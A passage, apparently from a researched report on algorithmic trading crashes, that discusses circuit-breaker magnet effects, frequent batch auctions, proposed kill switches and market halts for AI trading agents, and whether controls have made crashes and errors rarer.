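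A fund with $10 million of its own money and $50 million of shares would lose everything if the price reopened 20% lower after a halt. If it fears this, it can sell $20 million of shares before the halt, which limits its loss from such a drop to $6 million. Other indebted funds make the same calculation, and the buyers are pessimists who will pay only a low price. In the model, the halt rule makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it grows stronger as the price gets closer to the threshold.

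China's experience in January 2016 looks like this magnet effect. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index of large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell by 7%. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index was down 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. On 7 January it fell past both thresholds in less than half an hour, including the halt, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Bad economic news also weighed on Chinese shares that week, so the rule cannot explain the whole fall. By contrast, the working group found no significant magnet effect in the US halts of March 2020.

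The spacing of the thresholds may account for much of the difference. After the first Chinese halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading for the rest of the day. After the first US halt, the next threshold was six points away and would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes, so US investors had far less reason to rush to sell. Like a firm's own loss limit, a threshold is safer when it is not close to the level at which many people are already selling.

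### Trading in short auctions

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more radical change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, perhaps ten a second. The exchange would collect all orders that arrived during each interval and match them at a single price.

The argument for batch auctions starts from the way exchanges process messages one at a time. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade the S&P 500 fund SPY, and one of them has an offer to sell waiting in the order book when the E-mini jumps. The firm tries to cancel its offer, which is now too cheap, while the other nine try to buy from it. Nine times out of ten, one of the orders to buy reaches the exchange before the cancellation. To cover these losses, the firm asks a higher price or offers fewer shares all day. In a batch auction, it has until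 the end of the interval to change its offer, and if several firms want a cheap share, they have to outbid one another.

Budish and his co-authors showed that the race for speed achieved little. As firms became faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity to profit from a price difference between the E-mini and SPY shortened from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the average profit from each opportunity barely changed.

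Batch auctions could put more offers in the order book on ordinary days, so each sale would move the price less. They would also prevent some loops that depend on tiny delays, such as the circular trading in Clack and colleagues' model. If Eurex held an auction every 100 milliseconds, even its slowest confirmations, which take about 70 milliseconds, would usually arrive before the next one.

Holding auctions every tenth of a second would not remove the reasons for selling. The E-mini's fall of more than 5% in May 2010 took four and a half minutes, enough time for 2,700 auctions. A high-frequency trader with too many contracts could sell them in the next auction, and a fund that owed money to a lender would still have to raise it. Slower trading prevents a crash only if the delay is long enough for new buyers to arrive, and a tenth of a second is too short for a person to notice that anything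 is wrong.

Large exchanges have also shown little recent enthusiasm for the idea. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading.

### Halts for AI trading

In her June 2026 speech, the Bank of England's Breeden raised the possibility of a new market control for AI agents. Safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches would limit or stop trading across a market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She said the Bank's simulation work with BIS and Germany's central bank "can also explore" this idea. She also suggested studying whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' instructions.

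CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* gave the speech more weight, listing market-wide halts among the measures under consideration and describing a possible break with the Bank's long-standing view that existing rules were enough. Breeden did say that those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does.

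BIS's Project Logos was only beginning in June, and Business Quarter still described it as work in progress in late November. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report, and the project partly aims to explore ways of influencing how the agents behave. The results may be of little use for understanding flash crashes, because BIS is studying how portfolio managers divide money among investments. Simulating a crash would require market makers, an order book and traders who react within seconds.

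Popowicz (2026) reported in September, in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has also called for an AI kill switch. Switching off a model and halting a market would have different effects on prices. The existing US halts stop all traders at once, whatever software they use. If a regulator switched off only the AI agents, the market would lose their buy orders as well as their sell orders.

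Suppose agents do 40% of the selling in a falling market and supply 60% of the buy offers. Switching them off would leave 60% of the selling to meet 40% of the offers, making the pressure on the price one and a half times as high. If the agents did 80% of the selling and supplied 30% of the offers, switching them off would cut the pressure by more than two-thirds. A regulator would have to know within seconds which case it was facing. European exchanges can already identify the algorithm behind an order, but this does not show whether algorithms at different firms rely on the same language model.

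For now, most of the new guidance concerns controls inside firms. According to Business Quarter, the Bank has contributed to 12 practices for responsible AI use from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. They cover subjects such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. Jonathan Hall warned in his 2024 speech that heads of trading would be responsible for what their AI systems did, Global Trading reported. That responsibility gives firms a strong reason to prevent errors but much less reason to keep buying when others stop, since nobody will hold a head of trading responsible for withdrawing offers that the firm had no duty to make.

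### Have errors and crashes become rarer?

Nobody has shown that controls on firms and markets have reduced algorithmic trading crashes. Absurd prices in US shares have probably become less common, because price bands and the ban on stub quotes make them hard to produce. Among publicly known trading errors at US brokers since 2012, none seems to have cost as much as Knight Capital's. But sharp, brief price moves do not appear to have declined. Henrichs and colleagues counted more mini flash crashes per company in 2021 than in 2014, and several of the largest crashes since 2014 took place in currencies and cryptocurrencies, where US rules for shares do not apply.

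Large crashes are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. If a market has one every five years on average, there is a 37% chance that the next five years will pass without any, even if no rule changes. The SEC and the exchanges also introduced most of their new rules between 2010 and 2013, while trading volumes and strategies were changing, so it is hard to credit any one rule with a quiet period.

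The controls also affect which events researchers count as crashes. A share that might once have lost 60% in a minute now falls 5% before trading pauses, so it may not be counted even though buyers were just as scarce. Controls can also cause disruptions. On 3 June 2024, a fault affecting the published price bands triggered pauses in about 40 US stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, traded at about $185. The exchange cancelled those trades.

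Errors are harder still to count, because a mistake that a pre-trade control blocks normally stays inside the firm. Outsiders mainly learn of the ones that got through, often only when a regulator imposes a fine years later. A rise in fines might mean more errors or stricter supervision. The UK may get better records, because the Financial Conduct Authority has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. Firms could then report near-misses by their own programs, but they may miss those that involve interaction effects, because a firm may not know that its ordinary sales nearly triggered sales by others.
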